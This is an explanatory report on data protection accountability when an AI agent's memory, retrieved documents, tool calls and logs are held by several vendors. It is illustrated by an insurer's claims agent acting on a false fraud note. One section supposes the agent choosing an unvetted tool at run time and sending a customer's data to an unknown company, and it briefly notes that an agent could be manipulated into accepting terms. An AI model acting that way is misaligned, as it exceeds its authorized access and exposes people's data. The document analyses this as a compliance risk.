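# Accountability when an AI agent's state is spread across many organizations

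## What an agent's state is and who holds it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and carries them out by calling other software. For example, an agent handling a car insurance claim can open the claim file, request a repair estimate and release the payment. Most companies rent the model from one firm and the software around it from another, and buy storage, search and outside data from several more. The text and records that steer the agent are therefore stored on many companies' computers. When the agent treats someone wrongly, some organization has to find out what happened, correct it and answer for the harm, which is difficult if each company can see only its own part.

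Agent state is everything besides the model's weights that shapes what the agent does next: instructions, context, memory, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, tool results and permissions. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training. The AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, explains that an agent "learns" through changes to the stored text around its model, not through retraining. An error in agent state should therefore be easier to fix than an error in the weights, since somebody can edit the text. However, it is hard to find every copy and the company that can edit each one.

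Suppose an insurer uses an agent to handle car claims. The insurer is the deployer, the organization that uses the agent for its own purposes. It buys services from six vendors: a model provider, an agent platform, a memory service, a retrieval-store host, a tool server for repair estimates and a log service. One customer's file contains a false note that she once committed fraud. A clerk may have confused two people with the same name, or someone may have planted the note. The agent has already read it once, while answering a question about her policy, and there is now a summary in the agent's memory and a copy in the logs. The customer then files a claim for a crushed car door.

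### One step from start to finish

The step begins on the agent platform, the software service that assembles the context, calls the model and passes the model's requests to tools. The context is all the text the model receives for one step. The platform starts with the insurer's instructions to pay ordinary repair claims and send suspicious ones to the fraud team, then adds the customer's message. Next it queries the memory service for agent memory, which is information saved from earlier sessions for use in later contexts. The service returns one line saying that the customer has a history of fraud. The platform also searches the retrieval store, a collection of documents from which it copies passages into the context, and finds the original note. The context now contains the same false statement twice, from two companies, and unless someone has labelled the copies, nothing in the text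 shows that one came from the other.

The platform also adds tool descriptions, short texts in which each tool's operator explains what the tool does and what details it needs. Then it sends everything to the model provider. A language model has no memory of its own, as the AEPD points out, so the platform must include whatever the model should know about this customer in the context each time. During the step, the model provider therefore has nearly as much information about the agent's work as the platform does.

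The model returns a request for a repair estimate, with the make of the car and photographs of the door. The platform checks the agent's permissions, the settings that determine which tools and data it may use, and forwards the request to the tool server. A tool server is a service, often run by another company, that offers the agent data or actions. In the example, the platform and the tool server communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers. The AI company Anthropic released MCP openly in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*), and by July 2026 the project was counting close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

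The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately limits what a tool server can learn. Under the design principles in its *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the "host", which in the example is the agent platform. This protects the customer's privacy, since a firm that prices car doors doesn't need to know about an alleged fraud, but it also leaves that firm unable to notice that anything is wrong. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the US think tank New America, describes how a small mistake in one tool, such as a misread time zone, can spread through a whole chain of services when each tool has access to only a narrow part of the work.

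The limit is also not automatic, because the model writes the request and may include more than the tool needs, such as a remark in a free-text field that the customer has a fraud history. The AEPD describes such tool calls as "de facto partial outputs" of the agent, since personal data can leave the organization mid-task without the user or even the insurer noticing.

The July 2026 version of MCP also changed where a tool call leaves traces. Earlier versions could link a series of calls through a session number in each message's header. The new version has no such sessions. A server that needs to keep something between calls, such as a half-finished estimate, now issues an identifier, which the model includes as an ordinary part of its next request. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), this makes the state visible to the model. It should also help investigators, who can find the identifier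 in the model's context and ask the tool server, which keeps the estimate itself, for the matching record.

The server returns a price, and the platform adds it to the context for the next step. The model reads an unremarkable estimate alongside two statements about fraud, and it sends the claim to the fraud team. The platform sends a record of all this to the log service. Later, the memory service processes the session and saves a new line recording that the insurer referred this customer's claim for suspected fraud. That line is true, but it results from the false note, and it will look like separate evidence the next time the agent deals with her.

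### Memory, and the second memory in the logs

The companies that sell agent memory describe similar processes. After a conversation, the service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, works in the background to extract what seem to be the useful points and consolidate them with what it already holds. Microsoft also describes extraction and consolidation, and its service may merge duplicate or overlapping information about a user. No employee of the insurer wrote or approved the resulting text. It can omit doubts recorded in the original, so that a note reading "possible fraud, not confirmed" becomes "history of fraud".

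The AEPD divides an agent's working memory into short-term memory, which lasts for one run of a task, and long-term memory, which carries over between sessions. Long-term memory has three kinds. Semantic memory holds facts, often as a profile of the user. Episodic memory holds past events, which the agent can use as examples of how to do a task. Procedural memory holds rules for doing tasks, which an agent may refine itself. The false note could end up in any of them. Semantic memory would hold it as the line about the customer's history, and episodic memory as a model case in which a claim for a car door went to the fraud team. In procedural memory, it might become an instruction to ask for extra proof when a claim resembles that one. Such a rule would affect other customers, and a search for the original customer's name would not find it because the rule contains no names.

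The guide also sorts memory by how widely the agent may use it: across the whole organization, for one kind of processing, for one case, or for one user. Some deployers keep everything in a single store and let the agent pick out what it needs, while others divide the store by purpose, case and user. If the insurer keeps memory from claims separate, the false note can distort only her claims, but in a common store it can also turn up when the agent prices her renewal or answers a question about her home policy.

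Logs are another form of memory, one that people tend to forget about, and the AEPD calls them "shadow memory". Every component of the agent keeps them, as do the outside services it calls, because engineers need them to find faults and attacks. Logs also make it possible to audit the agent, but they accumulate personal data, including data about people unconnected to the task, and they can turn into surveillance of the employees who use the agent. The AEPD is especially concerned about components that serve several purposes. If the insurer uses one model for claims, sales and complaints, that model's logs gather the text of all three in one place, and the risk grows when an outside company runs the model. The AEPD proposes a "no log" policy for the shared component, which would record the origin and type of each request but not its content. The insurer would keep the content in separate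 logs for each purpose.

Model providers keep such records, on terms that vary by product. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes two kinds of stored data. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the logs are needed to prevent harm. "Application state" is the data a feature must store to work, and OpenAI keeps it for hosted conversations and searchable document stores until the customer deletes it. Data sent to an MCP server is subject to that server's own retention rules. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversation content by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models and keeps transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them.

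Where these copies are kept is changing. Large customers, especially banks, objected to leaving sensitive text with the provider. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an arrangement that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, due to roll out in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but no customer content. An insurer that signs up for such a scheme keeps records that its provider would otherwise hold, and becomes the only party that can produce them.

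### Who holds what in the insurer's case

The table assumes a typical set of contracts. "Read" means access in the ordinary course of business and excludes access that vendor staff might have during a repair or under a court order.

| Item | Who stores it | Who can read it | Who can change or delete it | Is the false note in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Agent platform | Insurer, platform, model provider during a step | Insurer | No |
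| Permissions | Agent platform | Insurer, platform | Insurer | No |
| Tool descriptions | Tool server, with a copy on the platform | Insurer, platform, tool server, model provider during a step | Tool server; the insurer can only stop using the tool | No |
| Claim documents | Retrieval-store host | Insurer, host, platform when it searches | Insurer | Yes, the original |
| Memory records | Memory service | Insurer, memory service, platform | Insurer; the service also rewrites records when it merges them | Yes, as a summary and in the later line about the referral |
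| Context of one step | Platform, and model provider during the step | Insurer, platform, model provider | Nobody, once the model has read it | Yes, twice |
| Repair request and estimate | Tool server, with copies in the context and the logs | Tool server, insurer, platform, model provider during a step | Tool server for its own record | Only if the model wrote it into the request |
| Logs of each step | Log service | Insurer, log service | Insurer sets how long they last; normally nobody edits them | Yes, word for word |
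| Monitoring copies of prompts | Model provider, or the insurer's own cloud account | Whoever stores them, within the contract's limits | Model provider on its own schedule, or the insurer | Yes |

The table includes the logs and monitoring copies because they also contain the accusation and may be the only record of the model's input that day. Strictly speaking, they are not agent state, because their contents do not normally return to a later context.

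Only the insurer and the platform can see the document, the summary and the context together. The retrieval-store host cannot tell that a line in another company's memory service came from a document it stores. The customer, who does not appear in the table, can read or change these items only by asking the insurer, and she has to suspect they exist before she can ask.

The table will look different for other deployers. One vendor may fill several of these roles, as a model provider does when it also hosts the agent and its documents. In another Anthropic product, the model only requests changes to its memory files. The customer's own software makes the changes and stores the files wherever the customer chooses, so the table would not include a memory service. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, concluded in its early work on agents that a system's design affects how data protection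 law applies to it and how people can exercise their rights.

That law classifies the same companies by who makes the decisions. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor processes them on the controller's behalf. At first look, the insurer is the controller and its vendors are processors, though a vendor that uses the data for its own purposes may be classified differently under the legal tests. The AEPD expects the controller to document the data flows and identify each outside party and its role, in effect to draw up a table like this one. The roles can depend on how the customer buys the model. Anthropic is the processor when a customer buys its models directly, but the cloud provider is the processor when the customer uses them through Amazon's Bedrock service. The ICO considers the difficulty of settling these roles along the supply chain one of the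 new risks that agents bring.

### Seeing, correcting, deleting and explaining

To handle a complaint from the customer properly, the insurer needs four separate abilities, and a vendor contract that secures one of them may not secure the others.

Seeing an item means reading it as it stood when the agent acted. The retrieval-store host can show the current version of the claim file, but if a clerk has edited the file since then, the version the model read may survive only in the logs. If the insurer has bought zero data retention, the model provider keeps no prompts or responses and will have nothing to show.

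Correcting an agent's state means changing it so that later steps run on true information. Vendors have begun to sell good tools for doing this within a single store. A preview version of Microsoft's memory service lets customers read, update and delete individual records, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how to restore an earlier version of a memory. But the insurer has to correct the document, the summary and the later line about the referral. If it misses one, the accusation goes back into the next context. Depending on how the memory service works, the service might also rewrite the summary from an old conversation that nobody removed.

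Deleting data means removing every copy, including those that no longer affect the agent's behaviour. Correcting a file can make the agent behave well while the log service and the model provider still hold the word "fraud" beside the customer's name, where an employee could see it or a thief could steal it. According to the AEPD, people's rights to see, rectify and erase their data cover an agent's memory and logs, and deployers must build the system from the start so that they can honour those rights.

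Explaining a decision means showing which items went into it and where each came from. The insurer needs a trace (the linked records of all the steps taken for one task) and provenance (a record of where an item of agent state came from and what was derived from it). Anthropic's hosted memory keeps an audit log that shows a customer which agent and session produced a memory. This helps, but in the insurer's case the log leads only to the earlier session about her policy. Someone must still work out from that session's records which document the agent had read.

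The need to explain a decision can also conflict with the need to delete false data. If the insurer responds to the complaint by deleting the false note everywhere, it destroys the best evidence of why the agent held up her claim. Rerunning the step may not reveal the reason, because the agent may not do the same thing twice. The AEPD warns that a single different word in the context, or a delayed reply from a tool, can be enough to change what an agent does.

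## Deciding which organization answers for which data

When the customer complains about the fraud note, some organization must have a legal duty to answer her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives most of that duty to whoever makes the decisions about personal data, and lighter duties to companies that only store or handle the data for someone else. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both versions predate AI agents, but they deal with the insurer's basic situation, where one company makes the decisions and several others hold the data.

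### The tests for each role

Article 4 of the GDPR defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data. A controller must have a lawful reason to use the data, tell people about that use, keep the data accurate, answer requests to see or correct it, and be able to prove that it has met these duties. A processor must follow the controller's instructions, keep the data secure, and help the controller meet its duties. The insurer is the controller because it decided to use an agent on car claims and to have it look for fraud. It therefore answers for the accuracy of the fraud note, even though other companies store it.

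Read literally, "purposes and means" would cover too many companies, because every cloud firm that picks its own database software is deciding on means. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree on how to read the law, therefore specified in its Guidelines 07/2020 that the controller has to decide the purpose and the "essential means": which data to process, about whom, for how long, and who gets access. A processor may choose the rest, such as hardware, software and security details. It may even sell a predesigned standard service if the customer receives a detailed description and approves it.

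This test is hard to apply to the insurer's memory service, because the service extracted a line about fraud that nobody at the insurer chose to keep. On the EDPB's reading, the insurer made that choice when it bought a product that works this way. That is a sensible result for the customer, who has one company to complain to. But the guidelines depend on the buyer knowing from the description what the service will do, and no description can list the facts that a model will keep.

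Under Article 26, two or more organizations that jointly decide the purposes and means of processing are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who does what, for example who answers requests, and make the essence of that agreement available to the people concerned. A person can exercise her rights against any of them, whatever they agree.

If a processor breaks the regulation by setting its own purposes and means, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller for that processing. If the memory service used the insurer's stored memories to train a better summarizing model without permission, it would become the controller for the training and would need its own lawful reason, but it would remain a processor for the storage. If the insurer had agreed to the training in the contract, the service would still be a controller for it, under the ordinary definition in Article 4, and the insurer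 would have to justify handing over the data.

A contract can't by itself settle which organization answers for which data. *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO's response to a consultation it held in 2024, repeats the British regulator's view that roles depend on "the practical realities of the processing". A vendor may therefore be both a processor and a controller if its contract calls it a processor but also reserves its right to reuse the data.

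### The six vendors in the insurer's case

The AEPD first asks what role the outside company would have if the controller did the same job without an agent. If an agent runs entirely on the controller's own machines, nothing more needs to be decided. For other agents, the AEPD's guide sorts outside services by what passes between them and the agent.

A service has no role in data protection law if the agent only fetches non-personal information from it, such as opening hours or share prices, and the service cannot link the request to a particular user. The same is true of a service that receives non-personal text to store, translate or reason about, but it becomes a processor if it links that text to a user as part of the job, for instance to save the context of earlier exchanges. A service is also a processor if the agent sends it personal data to work on. A company that supplies the entire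 agent as a service is a processor to the extent that it handles personal data of the agent's users or the controller's customers.

The AEPD, however, treats an exchange as one between two controllers when each organization has its own reasons for holding the data. For example, a company's agent may fetch an employee's billing records from a car rental agency, or a hospital's agent may send the cost of a treatment to the patient's insurer.

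Applied to the insurer's vendors, the list gives these results.

| Vendor | What the vendor does for the agent | Role on the AEPD's list | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Supplies the agent as a service | Processor | Using claim conversations to improve its own products |
| Model provider | Receives personal data and reasons about them | Processor | Training on prompts, or reviewing them for its own security purposes |
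| Memory service | Saves the context of earlier exchanges | Processor | Combining memories from several deployers for its own use |
| Retrieval-store host | Stores claim documents | Processor | Analysing the documents for its own use |
| Tool server for repair estimates | Prices a repair from the make of the car and photographs | None, or processor if it can identify the customer | Keeping identifiable estimates for its own price database |
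| Log service | Stores records of each step | Processor | Using the records for its own research |

Unlike the other organizations, the company running the tool server has a role that depends on what the model sends. If it receives only the make of the car and a close-up of a door, it may be unable to tell whose car it is. If a photograph shows the number plate, or the model adds a name and a remark about fraud to a free-text field, the company is handling personal data. It might therefore go from having no role to being a processor between one request and the next, without anyone at either company deciding that it should. The insurer would be wise to sign a processor contract from the start. The insurer can also reduce the problem by requiring requests to follow a fixed format, one of the controls the AEPD proposes for tool calls.

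The model provider's role is less settled than it appears in the table. The AEPD names retraining and security as examples of purposes unrelated to the original controller, and says such uses may be lawful. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days to catch people misusing its models has a security purpose that the insurer did not choose, so it is arguably a controller for those copies. That argument is weaker under the arrangement OpenAI previewed, in which the customer keeps the monitoring data.

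### How the EU Court of Justice widened joint control

The EU Court of Justice, whose reading of EU law binds national courts, has found joint control where the companies did not expect it.

In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about its audience. The company never saw any personal data, but the court held it jointly responsible because it had enabled Facebook to collect the data by opening the page and had helped set the criteria for the statistics. The court added that joint control does not mean equal responsibility, since companies may be involved at different stages and to different degrees. An insurer that deploys an agent would therefore still be a controller even if it arranged to see only weekly totals from the agent platform.

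*Fashion ID* (2019) divided responsibility by operation. A clothing retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked on it. The court held the retailer a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. An insurer that builds another company's tool into its agent is in much the same position. Suppose the company running the tool server received the remark about fraud and sold it to other insurers. The first insurer would answer for disclosing the remark, but the customer would have to pursue a company she has probably never heard of over the sale.

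The third case, *IAB Europe* (2024), concerned an association of online advertising companies that had set a standard for recording website visitors' consent choices in a string of characters. Members had to follow the standard, and the association could suspend those that did not. The court held that the string could be personal data and that the association was a joint controller for recording the choices, although it had no direct access to them. This joint responsibility did not automatically extend to the advertising that followed.

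The ruling probably does not apply to the project behind the Model Context Protocol, because the protocol sets how messages travel and leaves the companies using it to decide which data to send and why. A company that runs a compulsory directory of tools, sets rules on what they must record, and can expel them would be closer to IAB Europe's position.

*Russmedia* (2025) added duties that apply before anything has gone wrong. An unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, using a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held the marketplace a joint controller with the advertiser. One reason was that its terms reserved broad rights to use, copy and pass on the content, so it was not publishing purely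 on the advertiser's behalf. It therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. The EU liability exemption for companies that host other people's content did not release it from these duties.

Many tool servers and connectors come with standard terms that reserve similar rights, and after *Russmedia* those terms count as evidence that the operator is a controller. The duty to check in advance is also relevant to a system that takes in text from strangers, as the insurer's does if someone planted the fraud note. However, the court tied that duty to the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health and sex life, while accusations of crime come under a separate article. The duty also concerned publication to the whole internet, which exposes data to far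 more people than a claim file does.

These four cases all arose from websites and none involved an agent, so this section uses them by analogy. British courts may take account of EU judgments made since the end of 2020 but need not follow them.

### A vendor that cannot tell whose data it holds

The insurer might try to simplify matters by replacing names with codes before sending records to the log service, and keeping the key. Lawyers call the result pseudonymized data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU Court of Justice considered the effect of such a step. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with each author's identity replaced by a code, and only the board could match codes to people.

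The court held that pseudonymized data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Much depends on whether the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. But the board's duty to tell people who would receive their comments depended on the board's own position when it collected them. The comments were personal data to the board, so it should have named Deloitte as a recipient, even if Deloitte could not identify the people who wrote them.

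The insurer must therefore tell its customers about the log service either way. The log service may have a good argument that it holds no personal data and owes no duties under the GDPR. If it is right, the customer gains privacy, but the insurer can no longer hold the log service to statutory duties, including the audit and deletion terms that the law requires in a processor's contract. The insurer would have to write those terms into an ordinary commercial contract instead.

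In practice, few agent logs will qualify as anonymous, because they contain free text. A record with the make of a customer's car, the street, the date and her own account of the accident may identify her without her name. Removing enough detail to prevent this would also remove much of what an investigator needs.

### Knowing every company in the chain

If the insurer hires all six vendors itself, it has up to six processors. More often it would hire the agent platform, which hires the other five, and some of those would rent servers from somebody else. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorization before it hires a sub-processor. If the authorization is general, the processor must announce each change to its sub-processors so that the controller can object. The sub-processor must accept the same data protection duties, and the first processor stays fully liable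 to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB said that a controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, regardless of the risk or the length of the chain. This includes the lower levels of the chain, which large companies used to treat as their vendors' responsibility. Processors should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date. The controller must also verify that each company offers sufficient guarantees of protection, though it can check less thoroughly where the risk is lower. It need not collect every contract in the chain, but it should be able to obtain one when it has doubts.

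This is the strongest help that data protection law gives with the first task in the insurer's case, finding out who holds what. A company that follows the opinion will already have a list of names when the complaint arrives. The list includes the memory service and its hosting company, but it doesn't show which of them has a copy of the fraud note. The insurer needs the map of data flows that the AEPD expects of controllers to find that out.

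### A tool the agent picks at run time

All of these rules assume that someone chooses a vendor before sending it data. An agent can reverse the order, or do both in the same second. Suppose the insurer lets its agent search a public directory of tools. The usual estimate service is down, so the agent finds another, run by a company the insurer has never dealt with, and sends it the photographs and the customer's claim number.

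The insurer answers for the disclosure because it chose an agent that can do this. The new company's role is less clear. If it only returns an estimate, it looks like a processor, but it has no processor contract, which the EDPB regards as a breach by both sides. If its terms let it keep and reuse the photographs, it looks more like a separate controller, and the insurer needed a lawful reason to give it the data. If the agent platform had chosen the new company, that company would be a sub-processor whose appointment nobody had announced.

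The agent may also have accepted the terms. The AEPD warns that an agent could give consent or enter into a contract in exchange for access to a service, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. Its guide says an agent should not be able to give such consent automatically without some form of control.

Its main remedy is to approve a catalogue of services and block all others. That works legally, since the insurer can sign the contracts and complete its list of sub-processors before the agent starts. But it makes the agent less flexible, and flexibility was the reason for letting it search for services. A compromise would let the agent use unknown services for requests that contain no personal data, which, according to the AEPD's list, fall outside data protection law. This would require a filter that reliably detects personal data, such as the number plate in the photograph.

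### A connector added by a user

A connector is a ready-made link between an agent and another service, such as a mailbox or a calendar, which a user can often switch on with a few clicks. A claims handler at an insurer might connect her work mailbox so that the agent can find letters from repair shops. In its guidelines, the EDPB normally attributes what employees do at work to their employer, so the insurer is the controller for the agent's use of the mailbox, even if its data protection officer learns about the connection months later. If she connected it to look up a neighbour's claim out of curiosity, she would probably be a controller herself for that search, though the insurer might still have to explain why its security allowed it.

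The answer is different if the customer connects her own mailbox to a personal assistant. The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes, so she is not a controller, but it does apply to companies that provide the means for such activities. The assistant's provider could argue that it is a processor because it merely follows her instructions, but that would leave a processor with no controller, and nobody would have the full set of duties. Regulators are unlikely to accept this. The provider is probably a controller at least for what it decides itself, such as which connectors to offer, how much of the mailbox the assistant reads and how long it keeps that data.

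*Fashion ID* is a helpful but imperfect comparison. The retailer chose to put the button on its page, and visitors had no say. With a connector, the user makes the final choice from a selection the provider made, so both contribute to the transfer, but the law applies to only one of them.

### People who never used the agent

A mailbox contains messages from people other than its owner. In the insurer's case, it might hold a message from the other driver, or from a witness who mentions her own injury, and neither knows that an agent is involved. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, is the clearest official reaction so far. The commission, which is the lead EU regulator for several global technology companies, warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages exposes some of the most private data about a person, and that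 people who write to the agent's user probably don't know this is happening.

Several of the companies had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The Data Protection Commission holds that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and says it has secured clear commitments from the companies not to do it. Special category data, such as health data, may be used for training only in full compliance with the law, and the Commission is still discussing this with the companies.

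Roles are easy to assign for training, because a company that trains its own model on someone's letters is plainly pursuing its own purpose and is therefore a controller, whatever its terms say. The statement expressly covers only training, so it leaves open who answers to the witness when an agent reads her message, summarizes it and stores the summary. If the agent belongs to the insurer, the insurer answers to her and must inform her unless an exception applies, such as when informing her would take disproportionate effort. If the agent is a private person's assistant, the provider may be the only organization that could answer to her, but it has no relationship with her and may be unable to find her in its records.

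Collecting less data is a more dependable protection than any notice. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that has to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the list, including everyone else's names, or ask the organizer about that one person. The AEPD also questions whether an agent that handles complaints should keep past customers' personal data in its memory for later cases. In the insurer's case, both suggestions would leave fewer people who need an answer but don't know to ask for one.

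### Whether agents break the law or strain it

Legal scholars disagree about how serious these difficulties are. Fenwick and Minssen argue that agents break data protection law, while Beduschi argues that they only strain it. Regulators have so far sided with the milder view. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report on AI in online advertising, concludes that language models and agents create no new set of requirements in that industry, but can change how organizations need to understand and apply the existing ones. An organization cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. The ICO's Richard Nevinson likewise says that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

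The hard cases mostly support the regulators. Whenever a business deploys the agent, a controller can be identified under the tests, and it is the one the customer would expect. The timing requirements are harder to meet. Written authorization, a signed contract and a current list of names must all exist before the data move, and an agent with an open choice of tools cannot wait for them. A deployer can still comply by limiting the agent to approved tools. People who find that limit acceptable will say the law still works, though with difficulty, while those who think open-ended agents are the whole point of the technology will say it no longer works. The personal assistant better supports the second view, because in that case the law exempts the person who gives the instructions.

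### The dispute over joint control

The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, which opened the 2024 consultation, set out several scenarios for model providers. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, a company that develops a model will be a controller for much of the development work. Once another company deploys the model, the two may be joint controllers if both help decide how and why each operation takes place. The developer may instead be a processor or have no role in the deployment.

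The controversial part was the ICO's reasoning about "closed-access" models, which customers can use but not inspect. A deployer of such a model may have little information about it and little influence over behaviour that the developer fixed in advance, and the ICO inferred that this made joint control more likely. CIPL (2024), a think tank on information policy, was wary of this inference and urged the regulator to consider the typical relationship between the parties instead. The objection has some merit, because an insurer that doesn't know how its provider trained the model has still decided alone to look for fraud in car claims.

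The law firm Cripps thought the ICO's analysis sensible overall, and agreed that some companies call themselves controllers or processors when they are joint controllers. But it worried about how developers, deployers and the "myriad other entities in the chain" would divide the duties. If the insurer were a joint controller with all six vendors, it would have to negotiate with companies that serve thousands of other deployers on standard terms. They would need to agree on who replies to the customer, who corrects the memory and who tells her about the logs.

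The ICO kept its position in its December 2024 response, and reported that five of the seven organizations that answered its survey agreed with its initial analysis. That is weak support, though nine more replied by email, and the technology sector and industry groups were well represented.

Joint control would let the customer take her request to the model provider as well as the insurer, but with an agent this may help her little. A provider that keeps no prompts has nothing to show her, and one that keeps them may be unable to find hers without the insurer's help. If the insurer is the sole controller, there is a different problem. According to Slaughter and May's *Who's who in the GenAI supply chain*, deployers of closed models are often designated controllers without having the expertise, resources or information to understand and influence the processing. A duty on the provider to supply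 that information would get it to the insurer, which merely naming the provider a joint controller would not do.

### What the ICO is asking about agents

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, with accountability as one of its six themes. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the document is not binding but sets out how the ICO interprets current law. The responses will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, and the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law.

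Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counted 30 requests for evidence from the ICO, five of them on accountability. In the most specific of the five, the ICO asks what developers should tell deployers so that the companies can set out who is controller and who is processor. Under other themes, it asks for audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data, and for real examples of how organizations decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, a point at which a processor can become a controller. Separately, it asks whether uncertainty about data protection has delayed or stopped deployments. The answers would help to test industry's complaint that the present rules confuse people. The regulator concedes that many of these problems need technical and organizational solutions as well as policy.

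*AdTech 3.0* is an early indication of how demanding the code might be. The ICO found that advertising companies now depend more on their suppliers for information about how data is processed. It expects these companies to have evidence of data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. The insurer would not meet that standard with only a contract that applies the label "processor" six times.

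## Dividing duties between vendors and customers, as cloud computing does

Under data protection law the insurer has to answer its customer, but other companies do much of the work behind that answer, which includes patching servers, setting access rights, checking documents and keeping logs. Cloud providers have long divided such work with their customers through the shared-responsibility model, in which a vendor publishes which security duties are its own and which are the customer's. Vendors and industry groups are now extending the model to AI, so it is an obvious candidate for the insurer and its six vendors.

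### Who secures what in the cloud

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* distinguishes security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, machines, networks and software that run its services. The customer protects what it puts in the cloud and is responsible for setting it up safely.

The customer's duties depend on what it rents. A company that rents a virtual computer from AWS must install the operating system's security updates, look after its own programs and configure the firewall. If it rents only storage, AWS runs the operating system too, and the customer manages its data, the encryption options and the permissions. With finished software, such as an email service, the provider does most of the work. A platform, where the provider supplies an environment for the customer's own programs, falls between a virtual computer and finished software. According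 to Google Cloud, the provider always secures the underlying network and infrastructure, and the customer is always responsible for its data and for who gets access.

AWS also sorts individual safeguards by who is responsible for them. Customers inherit some entirely from AWS, such as the physical protection of data centres. Other safeguards apply to both sides, so AWS trains its employees and patches its infrastructure, while customers train their own employees and patch their own systems. Customers alone are responsible for a few, such as keeping certain data in a separate zone.

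### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the data of about 106 million people, most of them credit card customers and applicants, from the American bank Capital One. The data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. The bank kept its records on AWS, behind a firewall that it ran itself. It had misconfigured the firewall, so an outsider could make it forward requests. Thompson used it to reach AWS's metadata service, an internal address where a rented machine can look up information about itself, including temporary login credentials. The credentials had much wider permissions than a firewall needs, and they gave her access to the bank's storage. Capital One learned of the theft in July, when someone outside the bank emailed a tip.

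Responsibility was easy to assign under the shared-responsibility model, since the customer managed both the firewall and the permissions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud and for being slow to fix the weaknesses. The bank paid another $190 million to settle a class action that also named Amazon as a defendant, but no regulator fined AWS.

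The theft also depended on a design choice that only AWS could change. Its metadata service answered simple requests, while Google's and Microsoft's equivalents required a special header that a tricked firewall would often fail to send. Two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon over this. In November 2019, AWS released a version that makes this kind of attack much harder, but existing customers had to switch to it themselves.

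### Snowflake's customers, 2024

Snowflake runs a service that companies use to store and analyse large collections of data. In spring 2024 criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant, which investigated, notified about 165 organizations that they might be affected. Malware on the computers of employees and contractors had collected the passwords, some as early as 2020, and the accounts did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Mandiant found no evidence that the criminals had broken into Snowflake's own systems. The criminals stole call and text records covering nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers. AT&T later agreed to pay $177 million to settle claims over two breaches, including $28 million for this one.

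Under the model, customers are responsible for controlling access to finished software, so responsibility again fell on them. But they had poor tools for the job. Until July 2024, administrators had no simple setting to require a second proof of identity from every employee, and employees had to enrol themselves. Snowflake was also in a position to notice that many customers were losing data in the same way, which no single customer could see, and to change the rules for everyone. It later made the second proof the default for people using passwords on new accounts, and announced that it would phase out sign-ins with a password alone.

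In both cases, the published division of duties helped investigators quickly identify whose setting had failed. It did much less to prevent the failure, because the company with the duty was poorly placed to carry it out. The insurer would have the same problem if its memory service saved every conversation by default and left the insurer to find the setting that turns this off.

### Google's proposal of shared fate

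Google Cloud argues that the shared responsibility model "stops short of helping cloud customers achieve better security ...". Every service has its own settings, and most companies combine several services. Google attributes most cloud breaches to misconfiguration, and admits that the provider's and customer's duties during an incident are hard to define. Nick Godfrey of Google Cloud says in ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility* that the boundaries are too rigid and create security gaps.

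Google's alternative is "shared fate", in which the provider takes on more of the work of keeping its customers safe. Google offers secure defaults and tested, ready-made configurations that it keeps up to date. Customers can also use data about their security to get a cyber insurance quote from Munich Re or Allianz, under a programme that Google lists as a preview.

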